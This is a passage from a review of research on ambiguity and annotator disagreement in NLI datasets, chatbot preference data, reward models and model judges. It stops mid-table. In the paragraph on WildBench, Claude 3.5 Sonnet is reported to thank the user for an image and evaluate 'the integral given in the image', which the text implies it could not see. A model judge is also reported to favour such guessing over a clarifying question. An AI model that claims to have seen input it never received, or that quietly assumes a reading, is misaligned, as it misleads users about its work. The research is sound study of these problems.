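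These results challenge the view that annotators disagree because they are different kinds of people. Such differences should remain after the rewriting. A worker who needs near-certainty before choosing contradiction would still need it when the speaker is "sorry to share" the news, and one who had never heard "I'm afraid" used to break bad news should reject that reading. For the cat pair, all nine workers agreed once they knew which reading to judge. So the 7–2 vote may only show how often people choose each reading when they would accept both but can tick just one. It need not mean that seven people understand "I'm afraid" in one way and two in another. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's camps of raters could have arisen in the same way.

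### How much does this explain?

Liu and colleagues selected these items for their ambiguity at nearly every stage, starting with pairs that had already split annotators. The experiment used only the ambiguous ones, and whoever wrote the disambiguations knew which label each was supposed to produce. These choices made some increase in agreement likely. The 35.2% also doesn't show how common ambiguity is in ordinary text, or how much disagreement it causes there. Jiang and de Marneffe's counts are a better guide for disputed NLI pairs. They found a word or phrase of uncertain meaning in about a quarter of pairs, though some of those, like "many", are vague rather than ambiguous.

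The workers accepted 46.7% of the distractors, so they may also have been too willing to call an interpretation possible, but this can't explain the main result. If they had accepted every candidate at that rate, they would have accepted both true readings only about 22% of the time (0.467 squared). Even if everyone who accepted a distractor simply accepted every candidate, in roughly 47% of responses (93.7 minus 46.7) workers must have accepted the true readings and rejected the distractor. Accepting a distractor also isn't always a mistake, because some of the back-translations were probably good paraphrases.

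Disagreement among the experts is harder to dismiss. Four of the researchers independently annotated the same 50 examples, and Liu and colleagues calculated kappa, a measure of agreement, separately for whether each label belonged in an example's set. It was 0.65 for entailment, 0.62 for contradiction and only 0.44 for neutral. So even language researchers often disagreed about whether a sentence had a particular reading. Where they disagree, someone has to decide whether the example counts as ambiguous, and in AmbiEnt that decision depends on the judgment of whichever researcher merged the annotations.

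The experiment also doesn't show what workers had in mind when they chose their first label, because they saw the alternative readings only afterwards. A worker who accepts "I'm sorry to share that the cat was hit" may have noticed this reading from the start or only when it appeared on the screen.

### Readers who notice only one reading

An earlier attempt at crowdsourcing suggests that many readers don't notice the alternatives. In *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing*, Elazar, Basmov and colleagues (2020) studied sentences such as "I started a new book", where the reader has to supply an action. Linguists call this complement coercion. The action could be reading or writing, so "I started reading a new book" should be labelled "neutral", meaning that the original sentence neither implies it nor rules it out. If the speaker bought the book last week, reading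 is much more likely, and the researchers expected the label "entailment", meaning that it follows from the original.

Elazar and colleagues took sentences that named the action from novels. They deleted the action to make the first sentence of each pair and used the original as the second. Three workers labelled each pair. The workers had strong records and had passed a qualifying test with a perfect score, but their agreement (kappa) was only 0.24. The researchers stopped after 76 pairs because they saw no point in collecting more.

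In one pair, the first sentence says that a young man "finished his case", and the second says that he finished pleading his case. The three workers chose three different labels. According to Elazar and colleagues, a reader who thinks of a court case will choose entailment, and one who pictures the man packing a briefcase will choose contradiction. Only a reader who thinks of both will choose neutral, which they consider arguably the correct label. They suggest that people find it hard to keep two scenarios in mind and stay "locked in" on one until something prompts them to consider another. The researchers labelled some of the pairs themselves and agreed about as little as the workers did.

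In *AmbiStory*, Gehring and Roth (2025) found signs of the same thing when they asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how plausible a given sense of a word was in a short story. For a story in which the hotel blankets "were pretty lousy", everyone who rated the sense "very bad" gave it a 5. Other raters, who saw only the sense "infested with lice", gave it a 2 or a 3. Raters' comments suggested that they often did not consider rarer senses plausible without supporting detail in the story. Raters also chose the middle of the scale least often, which suggests that they usually preferred one sense to the other.

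However, part of the low agreement in the coercion study must have come from the task. In a second version, two workers read each of 200 sentences and added the missing action if they thought there was one. Kappa for whether they added anything was 0.18. For "After he had finished his studies", one worker added "pursuing" or "doing" and the other added nothing. By the linguists' definition nothing is missing. Both workers surely understood the sentence, but they disagreed about what counts as missing. The first version had a similar problem, because workers had to judge whether the second sentence added new information, and it is hard to say whether "finish watching this movie" adds anything to "finish this movie".

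The two studies are consistent if people usually settle on one reading but can recognise others when they see them. A tester who shows annotators only the instruction "clean up the old files" will learn which reading each of them thought of first. To learn which readings they accept, the tester can also list deletion, archiving and sorting as possible meanings. Listing meanings will usually reveal more ambiguity, and the list may include readings that nobody would have thought of alone.

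### Can ambiguity be separated from other causes?

Jayaweera and Dorr argue that NLI research should concentrate on ambiguity in the sentences. They reason that better instructions can fix gaps in the task and that studying annotators' habits requires information about the annotators, whereas ambiguity is in the text itself, whoever labels it. They propose a four-stage system that would detect whether a sentence pair is ambiguous, identify the type of ambiguity, write out the readings and label each one separately.

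This is appealing because it would replace one disputed label with several clear ones. But the proposal comes from a position paper that does not test the system. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has an established method for separating disagreement caused by ambiguity from disagreement caused by the instructions or the annotators.

Jayaweera and Dorr's own examples show how hard this would be. One text says that an organisation hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people when a new building opens, and the second sentence says there is already a waiting list. They class this as ambiguity because some readers infer a waiting list and others don't. But both groups may understand the words the same way and differ only in how readily they draw conclusions, as with Sir James's nod. Jayaweera and Dorr kept Jiang and de Marneffe's class of uncertain meanings almost unchanged but renamed it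 "ambiguity", which makes ambiguity look like a more common cause of disagreement than the evidence supports. On the other hand, they leave out cases like the Mughal Prime Minister, where the words have two definite readings and the instructions don't specify which one to use.

People also differ in ways that the wording alone cannot explain. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) reexamined the four annotators' explanations in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' dataset. The annotators' shares of neutral labels ranged from 44% to nearly 60%. Hong, Chen and colleagues also examined four workers from Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe's study who had 115 pairs in common. One relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%. Each group had read the same sentences, so these gaps must come from the people. In some cases, two annotators even gave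 the same kind of reason for different labels. Both noted that the text didn't mention something, but one concluded that it might still be true and the other that it was false.

AmbiEnt shows that ambiguous wording can lead annotators to disagree even when they would accept each other's readings. We have no reliable figure for how much of the disagreement over disputed items in general comes from ambiguous wording.

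### Can models name the readings?

If ambiguity causes part of the disagreement, a model that reads well should be able to notice it. Liu and colleagues tested six models in 2023. They told each model that a sentence was ambiguous, showed it four solved examples and asked it to write out the readings with their labels. Three workers judged the results for 50 items. The best model, GPT-4, succeeded on 32%. The dataset's own disambiguations passed a similar test 89.7% of the time, but trained linguists wrote them and researchers revised them, so this isn't a human score on the same task. Nobody asked ordinary people to come up with the readings unaided, and the coercion study suggests they would have struggled.

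GPT-4 was also inconsistent. For 76% of pairs of readings, it answered that the sentence might mean either one, but also that the sentence could only mean the first and could only mean the second. It scored 63% on a true-or-false test of such statements, where guessing would give 50%.

Later studies mostly addressed the simpler question of whether a sentence is ambiguous. For *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,529 sentences by altering 40 ambiguous ones, mostly by changing single words. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" stays ambiguous if "telescope" becomes "binoculars", but not if it becomes "book", because people can't see through a book. Four open models with around 7 billion parameters judged variants like these correctly only 36% to 53% of the time. Gemma, the highest-scoring model, answered "yes" almost every time.

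Karamolegkou and colleagues got a different result from the models' internal activations, the numbers the models compute while processing a sentence. A simple classifier trained on the activations for 142 variants of the telescope sentence separated ambiguous from unambiguous variants with accuracy as high as 90% or slightly more. But the variants were so alike that the classifier may have learned little more than which objects people can see through.

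In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) used a wider range of sentences. They calculated the average difference in activations between AmbiEnt's ambiguous sentences and their disambiguations. Adding this difference to a model's activations made the model more likely to call a sentence ambiguous. The effect was weak, but larger for sentences that really were ambiguous. It could also mislead a model, which in one case described a question about when the "current Dalai Lama" was born as slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title.

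In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that larger or newer models were not reliably better at recognizing ambiguity. They asked twelve open models whether each of 5,712 Chinese sentences and phrases was ambiguous, and 42% were. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 58%, and only two of the twelve did better. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 63% and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 50%. Mo and colleagues warn that one-word answers may understate the models' ability, and most models gave a more balanced mix of answers when they could reason step by step.

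In its written reasoning, Qwen3-32B sometimes missed a reading, sometimes attributed the ambiguity to the wrong feature, such as the vagueness of an abstract noun, and sometimes found both readings but then rejected one. For a phrase that can mean either "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery", it listed both readings, decided that the first was more natural and answered that the phrase was unambiguous. This is an error by the dataset's definition, but many people would also call a sentence clear if one reading is much more likely.

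Mo and colleagues also had models translate each sentence into English 50 times. One phrase can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base version of Qwen3-8B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gave the first translation 36% of the time and the second 46%. After that training, it always gave the first, while the trained version of the larger Qwen3-14B always gave the second.

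A common way to detect ambiguity is to have a model rephrase a question several times and check whether the answers vary. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, point out that the model has to interpret the question to rephrase it, so the new versions may all carry the same reading. They instead made small mechanical changes, such as replacing a word with a dictionary synonym. When they asked three open models directly whether a text question was ambiguous, an ambiguous question received a higher score than a clear one only 50% to 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their method reached 65% at best.

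Models do much better when somebody supplies the possible readings or types of ambiguity. On Gehring and Roth's stories, the best model's ratings of the given word senses correlated at 0.77 with the average human rating, compared with an estimated 0.83 for a person. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), researchers planted three types of ambiguity in each task, gave the models a list of types and told them to name exactly three. Between 88% and 96% of the types named by GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were correct. These models were also newer and stronger than most of those in the other tests, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

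Ana would not tell her agent that "clean up" is ambiguous, so how models behave without a hint matters more. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, the newest of them GPT-4.1, with and without a hint on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When given only the questions, the same models nearly always answered. Even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

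In a test described in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), more recent models still usually tried to answer in the first turn, and often assumed the wrong reading. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two open models could exchange up to ten turns with a simulated user, and their instructions didn't mention ambiguity. On one of the benchmarks, they made at least one wrong assumption in most conversations. An assumption counted as wrong if it differed from the reading that the test gave its simulated user, but a person who typed the same words might have meant what the model assumed. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so these results may be out of date for the strongest models.

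## Do people disagree about real requests to chatbots?

Annotators of sentence pairs choose from three labels, but requests to chatbots come with no such list, and researchers rarely ask people directly what a request means. They do have large collections of comparisons, in which an annotator reads a request and two answers and says which answer is better. Developers gather these for human-feedback training, in which a language model is trained further on people's demonstrations or ratings of answers. If one answer to Ana's request deleted the old files and another archived them, an annotator's preference could reflect how they read "clean up", much as an NLI label does, or it could reflect only a liking for short answers.

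An early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine answers to each request. OpenAI told them to infer what the user had meant and to skip requests that were very unclear. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, whose labels OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Because chance agreement is about 50%, these rates correspond to a kappa of only about 0.45 and 0.55, though Ouyang and colleagues call the rates quite high. Skipping the least clear requests probably raised them. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the contractors were not the users and may have misjudged what the users wanted.

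### How often annotators split

The most detailed study of such disagreement is *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It uses the individual judgments behind two datasets, whose requests come mostly from real users:

- MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators compared each pair, chose the better answer or a tie, and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better.
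- HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a gap of 1 between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

A pair of answers counted as diverging if the annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every judgment was a tie or a slight preference. So a significant preference for one answer and a slight preference for the other count as diverging, but two slight preferences in opposite directions don't. By this rule, annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

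Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. On MultiPref's five-step scale, two annotators who significantly prefer opposite answers receive sixteen times the penalty of two who are one step apart. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Developers who use HelpSteer2 may not notice how much its annotators disagreed, because the original release omits the pairs with high disagreement.

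### Why annotators prefer different answers

To find the causes of disagreement, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to check whether they could apply the categories consistently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6 for both datasets, counting a match only when two researchers chose exactly the same set of causes.

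| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
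| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Most of the disagreement concerns style, refusals or errors. Two people who disagree about whether 356 words are too many for an answer about gold and silver necklaces have understood the question in the same way. Counting all disagreement as disagreement over meaning would exaggerate the problem about fivefold. If the sampled shares hold for the full datasets, underspecified requests contribute to disagreement over about 8% of all pairs in MultiPref (20% of 39%) and 5% in HelpSteer2 (22% of 24%).

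One request in this category is "Pretend you are a postgresql server." A PostgreSQL server is a database program that waits for commands and returns data. In one answer, the chatbot says that it is a PostgreSQL server, designed to be robust and scalable. In the other, the chatbot agrees to pretend, shows the prompt where a user would type a command, and asks "Now what?" Someone who takes "pretend" to mean playing a role could prefer the first answer, but someone who wants to practise database commands would find it useless. The user's next message would probably show which was meant, but the annotators had to choose without it. Zhang and colleagues call this underspecification, although the request is ambiguous in the narrower sense, because "pretend" has two distinct readings here.

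The estimates of 8% and 5% may well be too low, because annotators' choices can reveal different readings of a request only if the two answers follow different readings. If both answers deleted Ana's files, an annotator who thought she wanted an archive could not show it, and might choose the politer answer. The estimates could also be too high, because Zhang and colleagues, like Jiang and de Marneffe in their study of sentence pairs, inferred the causes of disagreement from the text without asking the annotators for reasons.

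### Would the same answers divide people again?

In the CoMeDi workshop paper *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether disagreement comes from the request itself or from how people are asked to judge the answers. Thirty-three computer science students judged pairs of answers to 720 requests. The same two students judged each request in both formats, rating each answer from 1 to 5 and, at another time, comparing the two answers directly.

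Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But the students mostly disagreed about different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least 3 points apart, which happened for about 10% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons. Only about a quarter of the items that were ambiguous in one format were also ambiguous in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous" and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

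The experiment doesn't support a conclusion this strong. Suppose a lenient student rates two answers 5 and 4, and a strict one rates them 2 and 1. Their ratings are 3 points apart for both answers, so the item counts as ambiguous in the rating format, even though both students prefer the first answer. The two formats would therefore identify different items as ambiguous even if nobody's opinion changed. The students also never repeated a task in the same format, so the study cannot separate the effect of the format from people's ordinary inconsistency, which Abercrombie and colleagues found to be considerable.

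Even so, 39% may not be a fixed property of users' requests. When the researchers derived a preference from each student's ratings and compared it with the same student's direct choice, the two matched 60% of the time. Two different students working in the same format matched 54% to 59% of the time. The gap is clearer after correcting for chance (0.50 against about 0.4), but a student's answer in one format was still a poor predictor of their answer in the other. Some students may have had no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers who train models on human feedback should ask whether each label reflects a preference at all before asking how to combine conflicting preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev had also deliberately kept the instructions vague, leaving "quality" undefined, and detailed rules might have increased agreement among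 the students.

The choice of annotators also matters. Two crowdworkers and two experts annotated each MultiPref pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two groups often disagreed about individual pairs but ranked the dataset's six models identically.

### What users leave out

For *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 3,580 requests from five datasets that researchers use to test models. It classed only 1.9% as ambiguous, such as "What is a transformer?", which could be about electrical equipment or neural networks. It classed 18.3% as incomplete, such as "What is the best team in the league?", and 76.2% as open-ended, meaning that many detailed answers would do. Ambiguous wording may be more common than GPT-4o's sorting suggests, because earlier tests found models poor at recognising ambiguity. But missing information is probably the more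 common problem in real requests.

Malaviya and colleagues then tested whether supplying the missing information makes people agree. Three annotators compared two models' answers to each request. Some annotators saw only the request, and others also saw follow-up questions with answers, such as the user's budget for a trip to Switzerland. On average, 66% to 71% of annotators gave the most common verdict without the extra context, depending on the pair of models, and 74% to 76% did when both the models and the annotators had it. The increase was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of models. If two annotators always agreed and the third always differed, that share would be 67%, so plenty of disagreement remained even with the context. Rewriting the ambiguous sentences in AmbiEnt had a much larger effect, which fits the finding that unclear requests don't cause most disagreement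 about chatbot answers.

The extra context also changed which model annotators preferred. Without it, they preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both the models and the annotators saw the context, the annotators preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. When only the annotators saw it, they still preferred Gemini, by 51% to 41%, so the reversal came more from changes in the models' answers than from changes in how annotators judged them.

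In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues examined two weeks of real requests from three junior researchers to an agent that searches the literature and writes reports. They collected 203 cases in which a researcher rephrased a request after reading the answer. In 176 of these, the final version included information missing from the first. Of those 176 cases, 45% had lacked details about the scope of the question, such as a period or population, 37% had lacked precise terminology, and 33% had lacked preferences about the answer.

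The researchers did not know all of this information at the start. Someone who learns a technical term from the first answer and uses it in the next request had not left it out earlier, unlike Ana, who had a reason for wanting a tidy folder but didn't give it. In such cases, the intended reading becomes more precise during the conversation, so no answer key could have recorded it beforehand.

Wen and colleagues also removed the same kinds of detail from complete requests in existing tests and gave both versions to three agents. Removing just one kind could make the reports fit the original request significantly worse, but their citations remained about as accurate. The agents often didn't notice that anything was missing, and when they did, they often went ahead without asking.

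Models sometimes correctly guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), Yang, Shi and colleagues studied the standing instructions that developers give to models. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as warning about the weather when giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for requirements about format but 22.9% for those that apply only in certain situations. The guesses could also change between versions of a model. When the prompt did not request easily skimmed answers, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce them than the May version.

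Yang and colleagues asked three annotators which requirements were important and kept every requirement that at least one of them chose. A model could therefore lose credit for ignoring a requirement that two of the three did not consider important.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) argues that ambiguity is easier to notice than missing information, because the request contains the competing readings. This is doubtful for human readers, because many of Elazar and colleagues' annotators seemed to settle on one scenario. Chatbots have seldom asked about either kind of gap. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues used a model to label the turns in two collections of conversations with OpenAI's models. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of theirs.

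In a third collection, where a person played the assistant, users made such corrections in only 3% of turns. But the human assistants asked for clarification in just 2% of turns, so a low rate of questions does not by itself show that an assistant asks too few. Shaikh and colleagues say direct comparison is difficult because the people in that collection had different tasks.

### What a reward model learns from a split

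In human-feedback training, developers usually use the annotators' comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score called a reward. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. A common type of reward model, named after Bradley and Terry, relates the rewards of answers A and B to people's preferences like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

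Suppose response A deletes Ana's files, response B archives them, and six of ten annotators prefer A. If A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.6, which matches the vote. But developers often keep only the majority label, which is A whether the vote was six to four or ten to nothing. Training on that label pushes the predicted probability towards 1. Even a probability of 0.95 requires a reward difference of 2.94, and training the chatbot on that difference strongly favors deleting the files.

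Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets from an 8-billion-parameter language model. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed which answer was better, and still 0.66 when most annotators had called the pair a tie. The differences in reward for diverging pairs were similar to those for pairs on which people agreed.

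A small difference in reward was no better than guessing at predicting that people would disagree. A diverging pair had a smaller difference than a pair with high agreement 46% of the time in MultiPref and 48% of the time in HelpSteer2, while guessing would give 50%. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did not help, and neither of two larger reward models from other developers beat guessing on MultiPref.

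Part of the difficulty is that a single number per answer cannot show whether people are split. The best-fitting difference in reward may be the same whether everyone slightly prefers A or 60% strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict both an average reward and how much opinions would vary around it. On the same test, it scored 62% for MultiPref and 58% for HelpSteer2, and it predicted annotators' preferences about as accurately as the standard models. Despite the improvement, the model would still miss many of the requests that divide people.

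### Why guessing can score better than asking

Developers also use models as judges to compare chatbots. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the pairs from both datasets, with instructions from a popular test and the option to declare a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which annotators agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often for diverging pairs (57.3%) than for pairs on which annotators agreed (64.6%), but the rate rose to 65.0% for diverging pairs with significant preferences on both sides.

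Training an AI judge to reason may not make it better at predicting how people will disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared 60 set-ups on three tasks in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* Models that had learned to reason by training on problems with checkable answers were worse at this, but prompting for step-by-step thinking helped models trained with human feedback.

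How the judge scores clarifying questions affects tests of interpretation more directly. Zhang and colleagues had a judge give a score out of 10 to each of three chatbots' answers to underspecified requests. Answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48, while those that only asked for clarification averaged 6.94. The chatbots may have asked for clarification mostly when a request was especially hard to answer, which would make the comparison unfair. The comparison also doesn't show how the judge would score an answer that picks one reading without saying so.

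The researchers found some evidence on that in WildBench, a test that uses real requests and a model judge. Of the 50 requests that their reward model rated most divisive, eight were underspecified. In six of these, one chatbot asked for clarification while another answered directly, and the judge preferred the direct answer five times. Six comparisons is a very small sample. If both kinds of response were equally likely to win, the clarifying questions would still lose at least five of the six about 11% of the time.

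One of the most divisive requests linked to a picture of an integral and asked the model to evaluate the integral by three methods. GPT-4-Turbo said that it could not view images and asked the user to type out the integral. The judge gave this reply 3 out of 10, though Zhang and colleagues consider it sensible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image and evaluated "the integral given in the image", and the judge gave it 8.

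The cause may be that the judge scores a conversation before it has finished. Suppose ten users send Ana's request, and six want deletion, three want archiving and one wants sorting, in line with the annotators' labels. An agent that always deletes satisfies six of them, while an agent that asks can satisfy all ten after one more message. But a judge that sees only the first reply compares a finished job with an unfinished one, and it may give deletion a high score for all ten users.

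Human annotators face the same problem when they label training data. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that this is why chatbots so often assume one reading, as GPT-4 and Gemini both did with a question about "football". They propose that each annotator answer the chatbot's question and see its next reply before judging whether the request was fulfilled. A direct answer's score is the share of users whose expected answer it matches, which would be 0.6 for deletion in the example. A question's score is the share of users who get the right answer after replying, which could be as high as 1. Ties go to the direct answer, so that a model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

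Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this on factual questions, using simulated users instead of people. The method improved the match between three small models' answers and what the different users expected by 4 to 5 percentage points, compared with training on ordinary labels. This supports their explanation, but they did not test whether human annotators give lower ratings to replies that ask questions.

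Users can like being asked questions before they get an answer. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an assistant helped 180 people with everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. It asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering. These participants felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including some that broke a requirement shown on the screen. They were more likely to accept such an error if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. User satisfaction could therefore overstate the quality of a model's answers when the model asks questions first.

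## Do detailed written rules settle the reading?

Ana could make her request less ambiguous by adding a cutoff date, a definition of "clean up" and a ban on permanent deletion. More text does not guarantee more agreement, since Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters agreed no better when they had a whole paragraph to read. But that paragraph wasn't written to explain a particular sentence, whereas someone writing rules can define terms, give examples and state which consideration comes first.

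AI developers have written long, detailed documents that set out how their models should behave. Researchers have since checked whether different readers of these documents reach the same verdicts, mostly using language models as the readers. Disagreement between models can expose unclear wording, but agreement is harder to interpret, because models trained on much the same text could share a reading that the people who wrote the rule would reject.

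### One set of rules, three model judges

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for requests that such rules handle badly. They drew pairs of values at random from a list of more than 3,000 and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph that promises, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Five OpenAI models answered samples of these requests. Three judge models from different developers (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then graded each answer against the full text of OpenAI's *Model Spec* as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

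Of 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1% as problematic (non-compliant or ambiguous), while o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Judges who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree about 52% of the time, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.42.

Claude was stricter than the others overall, but it also passed some answers that o3 flagged. Claude and o3 disagreed on 32.5% of the answers, although their flagging rates differed by only 12.6 percentage points. So Claude must have flagged, and o3 passed, about 22.5% of the answers, while the reverse happened for about 10%.

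One parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer gave a detailed outline that left both out. o3 judged this compliant because the outline contained no falsehoods. Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be factually accurate. They agreed on what the answer contained but disagreed about whether an accurate and deliberately incomplete answer counts as factual. Claude was more lenient when a user asked how a bank assesses loan applications. It accepted a simplified example as educational, while o3 treated the same example as financial advice that needed a disclaimer.

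The method of combining such split verdicts greatly affects the result. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five answers failed for 9.7% of these requests if two of the three judges had to fail an answer, and for 49.4% if one judge was enough.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the rules rather than oversights. They think people would also find these points open to interpretation, but their figures cover only models. Because they built the requests to be difficult, agreement on everyday requests is probably higher. No judges graded without the rules for comparison, so a kappa of 0.42 does not show that the rules failed to help.

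### Rules about form and rules about purpose

Some rules are easy to apply. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 20 requests for each rule and language models as judges. One of OpenAI's rules is that a refusal should typically be a single sentence with a brief apology and no preaching. Ahmed and colleagues found this rule straightforward to evaluate. In one example, all the judges passed a short refusal from GPT-4.1 and failed the refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

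OpenAI's rule on imminent harm caused more trouble. It requires the assistant to try to prevent harm in a dangerous situation, but also to avoid advice that could injure somebody if it is wrong, and to offer generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked answers as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues object that CPR would prevent the very harm the rule is about, and conclude that the judges followed the rule's narrow wording over its spirit. The judges' reading has some basis, since the wording does discourage detailed physical advice, but it is unlikely to be what the company wanted. Checking whether the judges agreed with each other would not have revealed this.

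SpecEval mainly measures how often each developer's models follow that developer's rules, with one of the developer's own models as the judge. The rate was about 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The scores were similar when Ahmed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies. This is limited evidence that the judges read the rules the same way, because averages can match while individual verdicts differ. In the stress test, o3 and Gemini flagged nearly the same share of answers but disagreed on 23% of them.

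### Can better rules or better reading instructions help?

In He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, the unit is a single rule. He and colleagues took 56 rules from a 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had five open models judge whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. They measured disagreement by entropy:

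H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of judges who gave each verdict, yes or no. Entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented on more than half of the conversations. With five judges, even a 13% chance that each independently departs from the usual verdict would leave about half of the conversations without a unanimous verdict. But for the worst rule, that an answer must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment, at least one judge dissented on 94% of the conversations.

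This may be partly because Anthropic wrote the rules for choosing the better of two answers, and He and colleagues turned each one into a requirement for a single answer. A judge can often tell which of two answers shows more respect for equality, but it is much less clear whether, for example, a reply about spreadsheets "recognizes" a right to equality when the subject never comes up.

The first remedy was to keep the rule's wording and tell every judge how to read it. He and his colleagues wrote twelve strategies, based on principles for interpreting statutes in a handbook by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. Under the "narrow" strategy, judges use the ordinary meaning of the words, while under the "broad" one they consider the problem the rule was meant to address. On the five rules with the most disagreement, the best strategy for each rule cut average entropy by a quarter to a third.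 For the equality rule, it fell from 0.81 to 0.55. No strategy was best for every rule, and a few made no difference or slightly increased disagreement on a rule about preferring human control.

Without such guidance, all five models tended to read rules broadly, although most read some rules narrowly. The literal reading of the CPR rule may therefore not be typical of models. The two strategies led to opposite verdicts on some conversations, yet for a rule against making assumptions about the user, each strategy increased agreement. Two testers could therefore make their judges more consistent, one by asking for narrow readings and the other by asking for broad ones, and still get different answer keys.

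The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed new wordings, and another model judged conversations under each wording twelve times, once with each reading strategy. In the more successful version of the method, the researchers trained the first model with a reward for wordings that produced the same verdict under every strategy and stayed close to the original text. They then tested the results on 5,000 new conversations. In shortened form, these were the best revisions:

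| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
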